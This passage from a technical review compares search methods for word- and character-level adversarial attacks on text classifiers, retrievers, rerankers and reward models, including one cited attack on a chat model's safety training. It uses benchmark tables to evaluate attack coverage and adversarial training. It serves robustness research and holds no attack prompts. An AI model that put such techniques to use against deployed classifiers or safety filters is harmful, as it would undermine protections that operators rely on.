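The age of the models also limits these results. The full checks of text classifiers used small convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, and the models in the rare-output benchmark have at most four layers. If larger models respond more to combinations of words, greedy search would miss more on them, but a trend across three tiny transformers is weak evidence that they do. The obstacle to testing this is mostly the number of queries. A sentence with 68,002 allowed versions needs 68,002 queries,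 which is feasible for a current language model on a modest number of inputs, though none of these studies tried it.

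## Experiments that compare searches on the same allowed texts

For longer texts, most of the evidence comes from running several searches on the same inputs. If one search breaks 50 more inputs than another under the same rules, the weaker search missed at least 50, but the comparison gives no information about inputs that both missed.

### Fixing the setting and the query budget

The constraints can affect the success rate far more than the search does. Morris and colleagues showed this by removing one constraint at a time from their stricter version of TextFooler while keeping the search the same. With every constraint in place, the attack made BERT misclassify 5.3% of the Yelp reviews it had classified correctly. That rose to 22.9% without the check on sentence similarity and to 74.6% without the limit on the distance between a word and its replacement.

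Yoo and colleagues criticise earlier papers for changing the search and the allowed texts at the same time. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, but TextFooler filtered its edits by sentence similarity, while the genetic algorithm filtered its edits with a language model. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues was worse. They reported that their Metropolis-Hastings attack beat the genetic algorithm, but only the genetic algorithm had to meet constraints meant to preserve the meaning. Yoo and colleagues could not replicate the attack's results and left it out of their own benchmark, so the benchmark provides no evidence on Metropolis-Hastings sampling.

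Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's search with the genetic algorithm under the same constraints, first TextFooler's and then their own stricter ones. The genetic algorithm succeeded more often under both, so TextFooler's higher published success rate had come from looser constraints. The genetic algorithm needed over 40 times as many queries, however.

Some papers still compare searches that choose from different sets of allowed texts. Fazla and colleagues tested their beam search against BERT-ATTACK, which takes its substitutes from BERT. On a fact-checking task with an adversarially trained model, beam search succeeded on practically every input and BERT-ATTACK on 79%. But the beam search could also delete words. Human raters judged a sample of its texts, nearly all from attacks on that model, and found that only 7% kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no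 sense. The 21-point gap therefore can't be credited to the search.

The number of queries matters just as much. When one allowed text in a hundred is adversarial, increasing the number of random draws from five to 300 raises the chance of finding an adversarial text from 5% to 95%. A fair comparison gives both searches the same number of queries, or at least reports how many each used.

### The 2020 benchmark

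Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 film reviews from MR. They also attacked BERT on 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. Each search ran with three sources of substitutes:

- **GloVe**, a word embedding, in its counter-fitted version. A substitute needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word.
- **WordNet**, a dictionary that groups synonyms.
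- **HowNet**, the dictionary of meaning components that Yang and colleagues also used.

Every substitute had to have the same part of speech as the word it replaced, and every edited text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. No search could change a stop word or change the same word twice. The published versions of the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm could break these constraints when they combined two texts, so Yoo and colleagues added a check to restrict both to the same allowed texts as the other searches.

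The next table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp, with no cap on queries.

| Search | GloVe | Queries with GloVe | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 53.9% | 72.3% |
| Word importance ranking, unknown token | 33.2% | 187 | 55.3% | 92.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 62.1% | 89.3% |
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 810 | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 67.3% | 95.6% |
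| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 74.9% | 96.6% |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks only. A failed search usually runs to its end, so the average over all attacks is probably higher. If a search succeeds on more of the difficult inputs, its average includes those attacks too, which makes it look less efficient.

With GloVe substitutes, greedy search broke 395 reviews and particle swarm broke 472, so greedy search missed at least 77 breakable reviews. Particle swarm used about 25 times as many queries per success. The choice of search mattered less than the choice of substitutes. Switching from the weakest search to the strongest added 17 points with GloVe, while switching greedy search from GloVe to HowNet added 54.

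The Yelp results also make particle swarm look better overall. Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and substitutes, its success rate averaged only 1.2 percentage points higher than that of beam search with a width of eight, and about three quarters of this lead comes from the three combinations of BERT and Yelp. Particle swarm took 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, leaving out one outlier.

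On the shorter MR reviews, several searches tie:

| Search | GloVe | Queries with GloVe | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% | 12 | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| Word importance ranking, unknown token | 17.8% | 28 | 55.6% | 53.6% |
| Word importance ranking, PWWS | 21.0% | 41 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Greedy search | 20.6% | 35 | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% | 516 | 65.6% | 80.0% |
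| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 65.8% | 81.2% |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 2,413 | 65.4% | 82.4% |

Beam search, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm each broke 109 of the 500 reviews with GloVe, and greedy search broke 103. On SNLI, every search broke between 18.3% and 20.1% of the examples. Three quite different searches would be expected to reach the same total on the reviews if each had found nearly every breakable one, but the matching totals don't prove that they did.

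The searches differ more with HowNet, which permits many more substitutes. Greedy search broke 25 percentage points more of the MR reviews than word importance ranking by unknown token. PWWS, which also considers the effect of each word's best substitute, closed 20 of those 25 points just by changing the order in which words are replaced. The limit on sentence similarity is one likely reason this order matters. Every edit uses up some of the permitted difference from the original, so a search that starts with unhelpful edits can reach the limit before it makes the useful ones. Word importance ranking does make more edits than greedy search, changing 6.5% of the words rather than 3.4% in the Yelp reviews that every search broke with GloVe.

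How the genetic algorithm compares with greedy search depends on text length. It broke more inputs than greedy search in all nine combinations with short texts (MR and SNLI), but fewer in five of the six with Yelp. It picks words mostly at random, so in a long review many of its changes are probably to words that don't matter. It beat word importance ranking by unknown token in 14 of the 15 combinations. This agrees with the result of Morris and colleagues, since TextFooler uses word importance ranking and not full greedy search. However, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search of width eight in only one combination, and it used more queries in 11.

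Yoo and colleagues also measured success under query caps of up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, word importance ranking did best with few queries, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the cap rose. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm succeeded less often than the other searches, so particle swarm's lead on Yelp depends on allowing a very large number of queries. On SNLI, the benefit of ranking the words did not make up for the queries it used.

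Even the best way to order words depends on the query cap. A random order uses no queries, so it beat ranking by deletion or by unknown token at the smallest budgets, but it fell behind at larger ones. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and word importance ranking for texts longer than a few sentences, unless the number of queries is no concern.

The benchmark did not establish why greedy search performed nearly as well as methods that use more computation. Yoo and colleagues suggested that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, but Liu and colleagues later tested this and found almost no submodular inputs, which weakens the explanation.

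### When random choice is nearly enough

Berger and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that the constraints leave almost nothing to search. They had adapted a method from attacks on images. Their version, DiscreteZOO, tries several neighbours of a word, uses the results to estimate which direction in the embedding space increases the model's error, and moves to the nearest word in that direction. It performed about as well as greedy search, so they tested how well an attack could do with hardly any search.

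They attacked BERT on MR and SNLI, using GloVe substitutes and the constraints from the 2020 benchmark, and then repeated the attacks without the constraints. The table gives the MR results.

| Search | Success with constraints | Queries | Success without constraints | Queries | Words changed without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random pass | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Repeated random sampling | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
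| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% | 33 | 97.9% | 119 | 17.8% |
| Greedy search | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100% | 4,010 | 10.5% |

With constraints, repeated random sampling comes within 3.3 points of greedy search. Few words have many permitted substitutes. The average is 0.72, or 2.63 among words with at least one, so a random choice is often the best one. DiscreteZOO also samples at random, yet its success rate on MR did not vary between runs, presumably because it tried every permitted substitute each time.

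Without constraints, the attacks could replace a word with any of its 50 nearest neighbours, and almost every method succeeded on nearly every input. Berger and colleagues conclude that the constraints are too strict and the models too easy to break for meaningful research on search methods with this benchmark.

That conclusion is too strong for the benchmark as a whole. Repeated random sampling had an advantage because it alone could change a word more than once. The single random pass is a fairer comparison because, like greedy search, it changes each word at most once. It succeeded on only about half as many reviews as particle swarm. Berger and colleagues also tested only GloVe substitutes on short texts. With HowNet substitutes on MR, Yoo and colleagues measured a gap of more than 30 points between the weakest and strongest searches.

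The near-perfect results without constraints are also hard to interpret. Repeated random sampling changed more than a third of the words, four times the share that greedy search changed, without any check that the text kept its meaning. Many of its successful attacks may therefore have changed the text's correct label.

Between these extremes, when adversarial texts exist for many inputs but are not everywhere, the choice of search matters more.

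### Later comparisons

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) compared word importance ranking with TextGrad, a stochastic search that uses gradients. Both took their substitutes from the same language model. TextGrad gives every position a probability of being edited and every substitute a probability of being chosen. At each step it samples 20 edited texts, averages their gradients and adjusts the probabilities.

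TextGrad succeeded against BERT on 93.5% of the film reviews in SST-2, and word importance ranking succeeded on 87.8%. The gap was wider on the news articles in AG News, at 74.5% to 60.4%. On SST-2, the gap was 13.6 points when the attacks could change 5% of the words (31.6% to 18.0%) and 5.7 points when they could change 30% (95.8% to 90.1%). A 5% limit permits one change in a 20-word sentence, and word importance ranking, unlike full greedy search, can miss a single edit that would succeed.

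TextGrad needs access to the model's internals, and Hou and colleagues did not give the two attacks equal computation. They also counted the limit in tokens for TextGrad and in words for the other attack, so the allowed texts differed slightly. The results show that word importance ranking misses many breakable inputs, but they do not show how much of TextGrad's advantage comes from sampling and how much from gradients.

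A genetic algorithm again did somewhat better than a ranking-based greedy search when Burger and Walter (2025) tested a different kind of attack in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*. The attack tries to change LIME's list of the words that mattered most to a model's prediction, without changing the prediction. They tested nine ways of measuring the change, with four thresholds for success, on 20 texts from each of two datasets.

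The genetic algorithm had the higher success rate in 40 of the 72 comparisons and greedy search in 14, with 18 ties. But the same few texts appear in all the comparisons for a dataset, so the results are far from independent. The genetic algorithm took about 3.5 times as long as greedy search, even with a population of ten and at most ten generations.

Randomness does not always help a search. *ECHO* (2026) compared searches in attacks on a chat model's safety training, using the same scoring rule, edits and budget for each. Beam search succeeded on 48% of goals, greedy search on 21%, and simulated annealing, which sometimes moves to a worse candidate at random, on 5%.

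### Several attacks as a reference set

When nobody can list all the breakable inputs, the inputs that at least one attack has broken can stand in for them. Let B be the set of breakable inputs in a given setting, Bₐ the inputs that attack a breaks, and U the union of these sets over all the attacks. Every input in U is breakable, so U cannot be larger than B. It follows that

input coverage of a = |Bₐ| / |B| ≤ |Bₐ| / |U|.

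Suppose one attack breaks 45 of 100 inputs, another breaks 50, and 40 of these are the same. Their union U has 55 inputs, so the first attack's input coverage is at most 45/55, or 82%. If the set B of breakable inputs has 60, its coverage is 45/60, or 75%. Adding attacks can enlarge U and lower the upper bound, but we can't tell from the attacks' results when U has reached B.

Yoo and colleagues published how many inputs each search broke but not which ones, so we can't compute the union from their results. Dividing by the best search's total, as with PDP in the previous section, gives a looser ceiling than the union would. The table shows this ceiling for each search on BERT.

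| Dataset and substitutes | Word importance ranking, unknown token | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | Beam search, width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, GloVe | 70% | 84% | 80% | 90% |
| Yelp, WordNet | 74% | 84% | 83% | 90% |
| Yelp, HowNet | 96% | 96% | 92% | 99% |
| MR, GloVe | 82% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| MR, WordNet | 84% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| MR, HowNet | 65% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

The low figures are the informative ones because they show that a search missed attacks. Word importance ranking, for example, missed at least 35% of the breakable MR reviews with HowNet substitutes. A ceiling of 100% means only that no other search did better, so the search could still have missed some.

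True coverage could be well below these ceilings, because all the searches in the benchmark use the same score to guide them, the probability of the true label. All of them may miss an adversarial text that can be reached only through edits that barely change this probability. Adding a search that ignores the score, such as uniform random sampling, may improve the reference set more than adding a beam search with a wider beam.

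The inequality also requires every attack to have the same setting. The largest recent collection of combined results, in *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), does not meet this condition. *DecisionRobust* tested decision models, which receive an instruction, some material and a list of options, and return a choice or a score instead of text. It ran eight text-editing attacks on one such model, Jev, and counted a task as broken if any attack succeeded.

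They also checked whether each edit left the correct answer unchanged. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered each edited task without seeing the reference answer, and an edit passed only if both were right. In the next table, "checked" successes are those that passed. SST-2 is a sentiment classification dataset, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. The query counts are averages over these two datasets and two others, and include failed attacks.

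| Attack | Edits | Queries | SST-2, raw | SST-2, checked | MMLU, raw | MMLU, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | characters | 115 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 52.9% | 11.8% |
| TextFooler | words | 329 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 83.8% | 6.9% |
| SememePSO | words | 2,027 | 64.3% | 13.3% | 92.2% | 19.1% |
| Charmer | characters | 5,756 | 94.9% | 59.2% | 95.1% | 28.4% |
| All eight attacks | any of these, or whole sentences | – | 96.9% | 70.4% | 99.5% | 52.0% |

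On MMLU, Charmer broke 96% of the tasks that any attack broke, but its share falls to 55% when only texts that passed the check are counted. At least one attack produced such a text for 106 of the 204 tasks, and Charmer did so for 58 of those. It might have found passing texts for more of the other 48 if it had kept searching after its first success, because most of the attacks returned a single final text per task.

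These percentages are shares of a combined total from attacks with different rules, so they don't set an upper limit on how much each attack finds of what its own rules allow. TextFooler's checked successes on SST-2 make up only 17% of that total, but TextFooler cannot misspell words, so a task that only Charmer broke may have no adversarial text under TextFooler's rules. Charmer also used about 17 times as many queries, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the search rather than from the allowed edits or the query budget.

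Over all 1,332 tasks in the benchmark, including some attacks on numerical sensor readings, the combined success rate against Jev was 69.7% before the check and 36.6% after it. The check may exclude valid examples, since it rejects any text that fools either of the two judging models as well as Jev. The 69.7% figure may include some chance failures. Lan and colleagues sent each unchanged request to Jev eight times, and in one group of tasks Jev answered 10% of the requests wrongly at least once. On SST-2 and MMLU, this happened for 1% or fewer.

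A reference set built on one model is also a poor guide to another. When Lan and colleagues gave the same edited texts to five other decision models, the checked combined success rate fell to between 12.5% and 22.5%. None of the attacks had searched for texts that fool those models, so the lower rates could come from missed examples as well as greater robustness.

### How varied the examples are

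Almost all of these experiments measure input coverage, partly because of the software they use. The TextAttack library returns at most one adversarial example per input, as Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. Two searches that break the same input may find different texts. In one of Burger and Walter's examples, both searches succeeded with a single edit to a patient's description of symptoms, but the genetic algorithm changed "really" to "truly" and greedy search changed "lot" to "batches".

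Roth and colleagues fine-tuned a paraphrasing language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding paraphrases that lowered the classifier's confidence in the true label and met a set of constraints. The model then generated 48 candidates for each input, and the attack succeeded if any of them was adversarial.

They compared several ways of drawing the 48 candidates. Sampling picks each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. Beam search keeps the 48 most probable partial sentences. It ranks texts by how likely the paraphrasing model is to write them, whereas the beam search in the benchmarks above ranks them by their effect on the classifier. A third method, low-diversity beam search, divides the beam into six groups and penalises groups for resembling each other. The table gives the success rates on film reviews and financial news, using the better of two fine-tuned models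 in each case.

| Method | Film reviews, before fine-tuning | Film reviews, after | Financial news, before | Financial news, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 30.6% | 46.8% | 20.8% | 83.6% |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 85.5% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Low-diversity beam search | 20.6% | 57.7% | 13.2% | 79.9% |

Before fine-tuning, sampling found adversarial paraphrases for about twice as many inputs as beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable paraphrases, which tend to resemble each other, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Random draws vary more. After fine-tuning, the model's most probable paraphrases were often adversarial, and beam search did better.

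Roth and colleagues measured variety by grouping similar texts into clusters and counting the clusters, with each text outside any cluster counting as one. After fine-tuning, sampling produced fewer distinct examples on average than any other method, including ordinary beam search, and low-diversity beam search produced the most. They think fine-tuning had concentrated the model's probability on a few words at each step, so independent draws kept producing much the same sentence. The number of different word pairs in the sampled texts also fell as training went on.

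A sampler trained to succeed can return to the same few successes, so random choice does not guarantee variety. With beam search, the best fine-tuned models produced an average of 19.6 adversarial examples per input in 48 queries on film reviews and 27.6 on financial news. Nobody can convert these averages into set coverage, because free paraphrases have no fixed list of allowed texts.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) describes a million generated texts, more than 70% of which counted as unique. A text counted as unique if no other text in the collection contained 80% or more of its four-word sequences, so two texts could share three quarters of these sequences and both count. The measure compares the generated texts only with each other, so a generator could score 100% even if it never produced an entire class of adversarial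 texts.

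## Experiments that train on one attack and test with others

Adversarial training aims for a model that gets every allowed text right, including the one on which its error is largest. With θ for the model's parameters and L for its loss, training should choose θ to minimise the average, over the training inputs, of

max { L(z, y, θ) : z in S(x) }.

Finding this maximum at every training step is infeasible when S(x) is large, so an attack supplies a text z instead. Training then minimises the loss on z, which is only a lower bound on the maximum and may be well below it. This bound can fall because the model has learned to resist the texts the attack finds, while the loss on the texts the attack misses stays high. If the model is then tested with the same attack, the attack searches for the kinds of text that the model has just trained on.

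### How an attack can overstate the gain from training

In the earlier example, a model classifies 100 inputs correctly, 60 of them are breakable, and an attack breaks 45. Suppose the model is then trained on this attack and still classifies all 100 unedited inputs correctly. The attack now breaks only 10, but 50 still have an eligible adversarial example.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Change |
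|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable inputs | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Inputs the attack breaks | 45 | 10 | −35 |
| Breakable inputs the attack misses | 15 | 40 | +25 |
| Measured robust accuracy | 55% | 90% | +35 points |
| True robust accuracy | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Input coverage | 75% | 20% | −55 points |

The success rate fell by 35 points, but true robust accuracy rose by only 10. If coverage had stayed at 75%, the attack would have broken 37 or 38 of the 50 breakable inputs, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the drop in coverage.

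Breakable inputs that an attack misses count as robust, so the attack overstates the gain from training by the increase in missed inputs, which is 40 − 15 = 25 points here. An attack with low coverage still measures the gain correctly if it misses as many breakable inputs after training as before, and it understates the gain if it misses fewer.

A second attack can expose the exaggeration. If its coverage stays at 80%, it breaks 48 inputs before training and 40 after, and this fall of 8 points is close to the true 10. But the second attack might also miss many of the same inputs as the first, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the first attack's coverage.

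### Four causes of poor transfer

A defence transfers poorly when a model resists the attack it trained on but not a second one. The table lists four possible causes and a test for each.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed examples | Adversarial examples remain under the same rules, but the first attack does not find them | Check every allowed text before and after training |
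| Different rules | The second attack can make edits that the first could not | Keep the search and change only the rules |
| Misleading scores | Training changes the model's probabilities or gradients so that they lead the search away from examples that still exist | On the same allowed texts, compare a guided search with one that ignores the scores |
| Outdated examples | The training examples come from an old model and miss the new model's weaknesses | Use the same attack to make equally many examples offline and online |

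These causes can overlap, because misleading scores are one reason an attack misses examples. A full check can therefore show how much the attack missed without showing whether misleading scores caused the misses.

### Full checks before and after HotFlip training

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* best isolates the effect of missed examples. In each of its nine settings, HotFlip generates the training examples against the current model, and the exhaustive check uses the same rules as HotFlip, so outdated examples and different rules can't explain the results. The next table shows how many points HotFlip training added to HotFlip accuracy and to exhaustive accuracy.

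| Text and permitted edits | Gain in HotFlip accuracy | Gain in exhaustive accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, characters: swap, replace | 14.2 | 24.8 | −10.6 |
| News, characters: delete, replace | 5.9 | 20.2 | −14.3 |
| News, characters: insert, replace | 6.8 | 23.6 | −16.8 |
| Reviews, words: delete, synonym | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Reviews, words: duplicate, synonym | 12.9 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
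| Reviews, words: delete, duplicate, synonym | 14.2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Reviews, characters: swap, replace | 27.4 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Reviews, characters: delete, replace | 16.4 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Reviews, characters: insert, replace | 19.4 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

Measuring with HotFlip overstates the gain in all six settings with film reviews. The setting with swapped and replaced characters, where input coverage fell from 75% to 20%, closely matches the 100-input example. Accuracy under HotFlip rose to 63.9%, but accuracy under exhaustive search rose only to 34.8%. Accuracy on unedited reviews also fell, from 77.0% to 71.4%, so some inputs stopped being breakable only because the model now misclassifies them before any edit.

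On news articles, measuring with HotFlip understates the gain from training. With swapped and replaced characters, accuracy under exhaustive search rose from 60.1% to 84.9%, so training fixed nearly all the breakable inputs, including those that HotFlip had missed, even though the attack used in training had only 58% input coverage. The model may have learned to rely on the later text of each article, because edits could only touch the start, whereas in a short review they could fall anywhere.

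The choice of test can change which defence looks better. The researchers also trained models on one randomly drawn allowed text instead of the one HotFlip found. With inserted and replaced characters in reviews, HotFlip accuracy was 70.4% after HotFlip training and 57.0% after random training, but exhaustive accuracy was slightly higher after random training (33.8%) than after HotFlip training (33.4%). In the other eight settings, HotFlip training did better on both measures.

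Another comparison changes only how thoroughly training searches. The paper's own method, A3T, searches for harmful edits of some kinds and uses mathematical bounds for the others. One version searches with HotFlip, and another tries every combination of the edits assigned to the search. In the three settings with character edits to reviews, trying every combination raised exhaustive accuracy by 10.5 to 13.5 points. HotFlip accuracy changed by −1.3 to 4.3 points, so a test with HotFlip would have shown little of the benefit. On news articles, where HotFlip training already worked well, the more thorough search raised exhaustive accuracy by at most one point.

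Against swapped and replaced characters in reviews, a model trained with bounds alone reached an exhaustive accuracy of 47.0%, slightly less than A3T with the full search, but its accuracy on unedited reviews dropped to 58.8%. The bounds include inputs that no permitted edit can produce, and training the model to resist those inputs lowers its accuracy.

### Greedy, best-first and random training

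Ivgi and Berant trained models on examples from greedy, best-first and random searches, all choosing from the same allowed texts. For offline augmentation, they attacked an ordinary model once on each training input, then trained a new model on the original and edited texts. For online augmentation, they generated half of every training batch by attacking the current model.

They also tried offline augmentation with random allowed texts, without running any model to choose them. The table gives robust accuracy against TextFooler and best-first search combined, and training time as a multiple of ordinary training.

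| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | Wikipedia questions | Time, IMDB | Time, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 random text per input, offline | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 random texts per input, offline | 83.6% | 57.0% | 58.4% | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 8 random texts per input, offline | 83.3% | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56.1 | 8.6 |
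| Best-first search, offline | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| Random search, online | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | 249.3 | 280.4 |
| TextFooler, online | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58.0 | 28.1 |
| Best-first search, online | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 270.7 | 215.9 |

Ivgi and Berant conclude that four to eight random texts per input match or beat offline attacks in about a tenth of the time. This clearly holds on IMDB, where four random texts gave higher robust accuracy than either offline attack in less than a twelfth of the time. On the Wikipedia questions, eight random texts did about as well as offline TextFooler but took slightly longer. On SST-2, the offline methods were within 1.3 points of each other, and TextFooler took less time than four random texts.

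The model trained on random texts also had more examples to learn from. With only one random text per input, training worked about as well as with TextFooler's examples on IMDB, but about nine points worse on the Wikipedia questions. An example from an attack can therefore help more than a random text, but random texts take so little computation to generate that a model can train on several for each input.

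### Fresh examples and old ones

The offline and online results give some evidence about the effect of outdated examples. On IMDB, switching TextFooler from offline to online raised robust accuracy from 49.0% to 67.4% and hardly changed the training time. With best-first search, the switch raised robust accuracy from 54.3% to 78.9%, but training took 4.5 times as long. The gains were 3.8 and 6.4 points on the Wikipedia questions and less than a point on SST-2. Fresh examples helped most where S(x) was largest, but three datasets are too few to establish a rule.

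The comparison doesn't control for the number of examples, because online augmentation provides more of them by making a new one each time an input comes up. But quantity alone probably doesn't explain the IMDB gain, since going from 8 to 12 random texts per input changed robust accuracy there from 60.9% to 60.1%.

### Do trained models mislead the search?

Ivgi and Berant also tested the IMDB models with each of four attacks. One is random sampling, which doesn't use scores to choose texts, so misleading scores can't affect it. The table gives robust accuracy against each attack.

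| Training | Random sampling | TextFooler | Best-first search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| TextFooler, offline | 67.7% | 77.5% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Best-first search, offline | 75.4% | 76.9% | 58.6% | 64.1% |
| Random search, online | 87.0% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| TextFooler, online | 81.1% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| Best-first search, online | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

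Offline TextFooler training made the model 7.3 points more robust against TextFooler and 5.4 points less robust against random sampling. TextFooler broke more reviews than random sampling on the ordinary model but fewer on the trained model, a pattern that misleading scores would produce.

But there are reasons to doubt that explanation. Best-first search and the genetic algorithm also follow the model's probabilities, and their results improved by only 2.6 points each, so the probabilities still gave some guidance. The model may have learned to resist the edits that TextFooler tends to choose while becoming more vulnerable to others. The pattern also didn't appear on the Wikipedia questions, where the same training raised robust accuracy against random sampling from 62.1% to 71.0%.

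Online training transferred much better. Online training on TextFooler raised robust accuracy by 14.0 points against TextFooler, 19.8 against best-first search and 19.6 against the genetic algorithm. Training on best-first search raised it by 29.1 points against best-first search and 27.8 against the genetic algorithm. Training on one search can therefore protect against others with the same rules, including a stochastic one.

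### Attacks with different rules

To isolate the effect of the rules, an experiment should keep the search fixed and change only the permitted edits. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) comes close with two versions of an attack called A2T. Both rank words by gradient and apply the same checks on part of speech and sentence similarity, but one takes substitutes from a counter-fitted embedding and the other from a language model. The table gives their success rates against BERT, using fresh attacks on 1,000 test inputs per dataset.

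| Training | IMDB, embedding | IMDB, language model | SNLI, embedding | SNLI, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 76.6% | 53.3% | 77.9% |
| On the embedding version | 12.7% | 61.7% | 15.6% | 76.7% |
| On the language-model version | 34.5% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 37.1% |

On SNLI, training on the embedding version of the attack cut that version's success by 37.7 points but cut the language-model version's by only 1.2. More protection carried over on IMDB, where the same training cut the language-model version's success by 14.9 points.

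Results against published attacks also depended on the dataset. On IMDB, training on the embedding version of A2T cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 66.0% and that of PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, from 87.5% to 70.9%. On SNLI, TextFooler's success rate fell only from 97.5% to 92.2%, and on Yelp it rose from 55.9% to 57.9%. TextFooler also uses a counter-fitted embedding, but A2T's stricter constraints rule out many of the texts that TextFooler tries.

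Yoo and Qi report that training on A2T lowered the success rates of four published attacks in all but five comparisons, but many of the drops were small. For BERT trained on the embedding version, the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and PWWS on MR and SNLI fell by between 0.8 and 5.3 points. With 1,000 test inputs, a difference of one point could easily be due to chance.

They also tested the trained models on 1,000 adversarial examples that had fooled ordinary BERT. The trained models got over 70% of them right on IMDB and Yelp, compared with 0% for ordinary BERT. This is a much weaker test than a fresh attack. Ordinary BERT scored 0% only because the researchers selected examples that fooled it, and a different model would probably get some right even without adversarial training.

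Hou and colleagues found a similar gap between sources of substitutes. They trained BERT on TextFooler's examples for SST-2 and tested it with four attacks, three of which (BERT-ATTACK, BAE and their own TextGrad) take substitutes from a language model. The table gives accuracy on unedited reviews and robust accuracy against each attack.

| Training | Unedited | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | BAE | TextGrad |
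|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% | 6.0% |
| On TextFooler | 88.2% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 16.0% |
| On TextGrad | 80.4% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% | 50.6% |

TextFooler training added 34 points against TextFooler but only 7 to 10 against the other attacks. BERT-ATTACK also uses a greedy search, so its different substitutes probably explain much of the smaller gain against it. TextGrad training transferred more widely, adding 18 points even against TextFooler, but it lowered accuracy on unedited reviews by nearly 13 points. The experiment does not show whether the wider protection came from TextGrad's search or from its substitutes.

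### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

The same questions arise for models that score texts. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies three kinds. A retriever finds passages relevant to a query, a reranker puts the retrieved passages in order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers. Against a retriever or reranker, an attack that edits an irrelevant passage succeeds if that passage is then ranked first. Against a reward model, an attack edits the worse of two answers and succeeds if that answer then outscores the better one.

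Their editing attacks all use beam search with a width of 16, testing 256 candidates at each step for up to 512 steps. They swap tokens using HotFlip's gradients, make simple character and word edits, or swap words using a language model's suggestions. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises. The figures in parentheses in the next table are the average numbers of edit steps, with each failure counted as 512.

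| Model and training | HotFlip swaps | Character and word edits | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 100% (16) | 99.7% (63) | 100% (34) | 31.2% |
| Retriever, HotFlip | 100% (18) | 99.7% (66) | 100% (35) | 30.2% |
| Reranker, ordinary | 97.9% (62) | 94.2% (122) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Reranker, HotFlip | 88.3% (178) | 85.2% (202) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
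| Reward model, ordinary | 95.3% (94) | 93.3% (98) | 99.3% (49) | 2.3% |
| Reward model, HotFlip | 68.3% (258) | 73.7% (226) | 97.0% (76) | 2.0% |

Training the reward model on HotFlip swaps cut the success rate of HotFlip attacks from 95.3% to 68.3%, but the success rate of language-model swaps fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%. The training did make language-model swaps harder, since successful attacks took about 63 steps on average instead of 45. With a tighter limit on steps, some of this protection would have appeared as a lower success rate.

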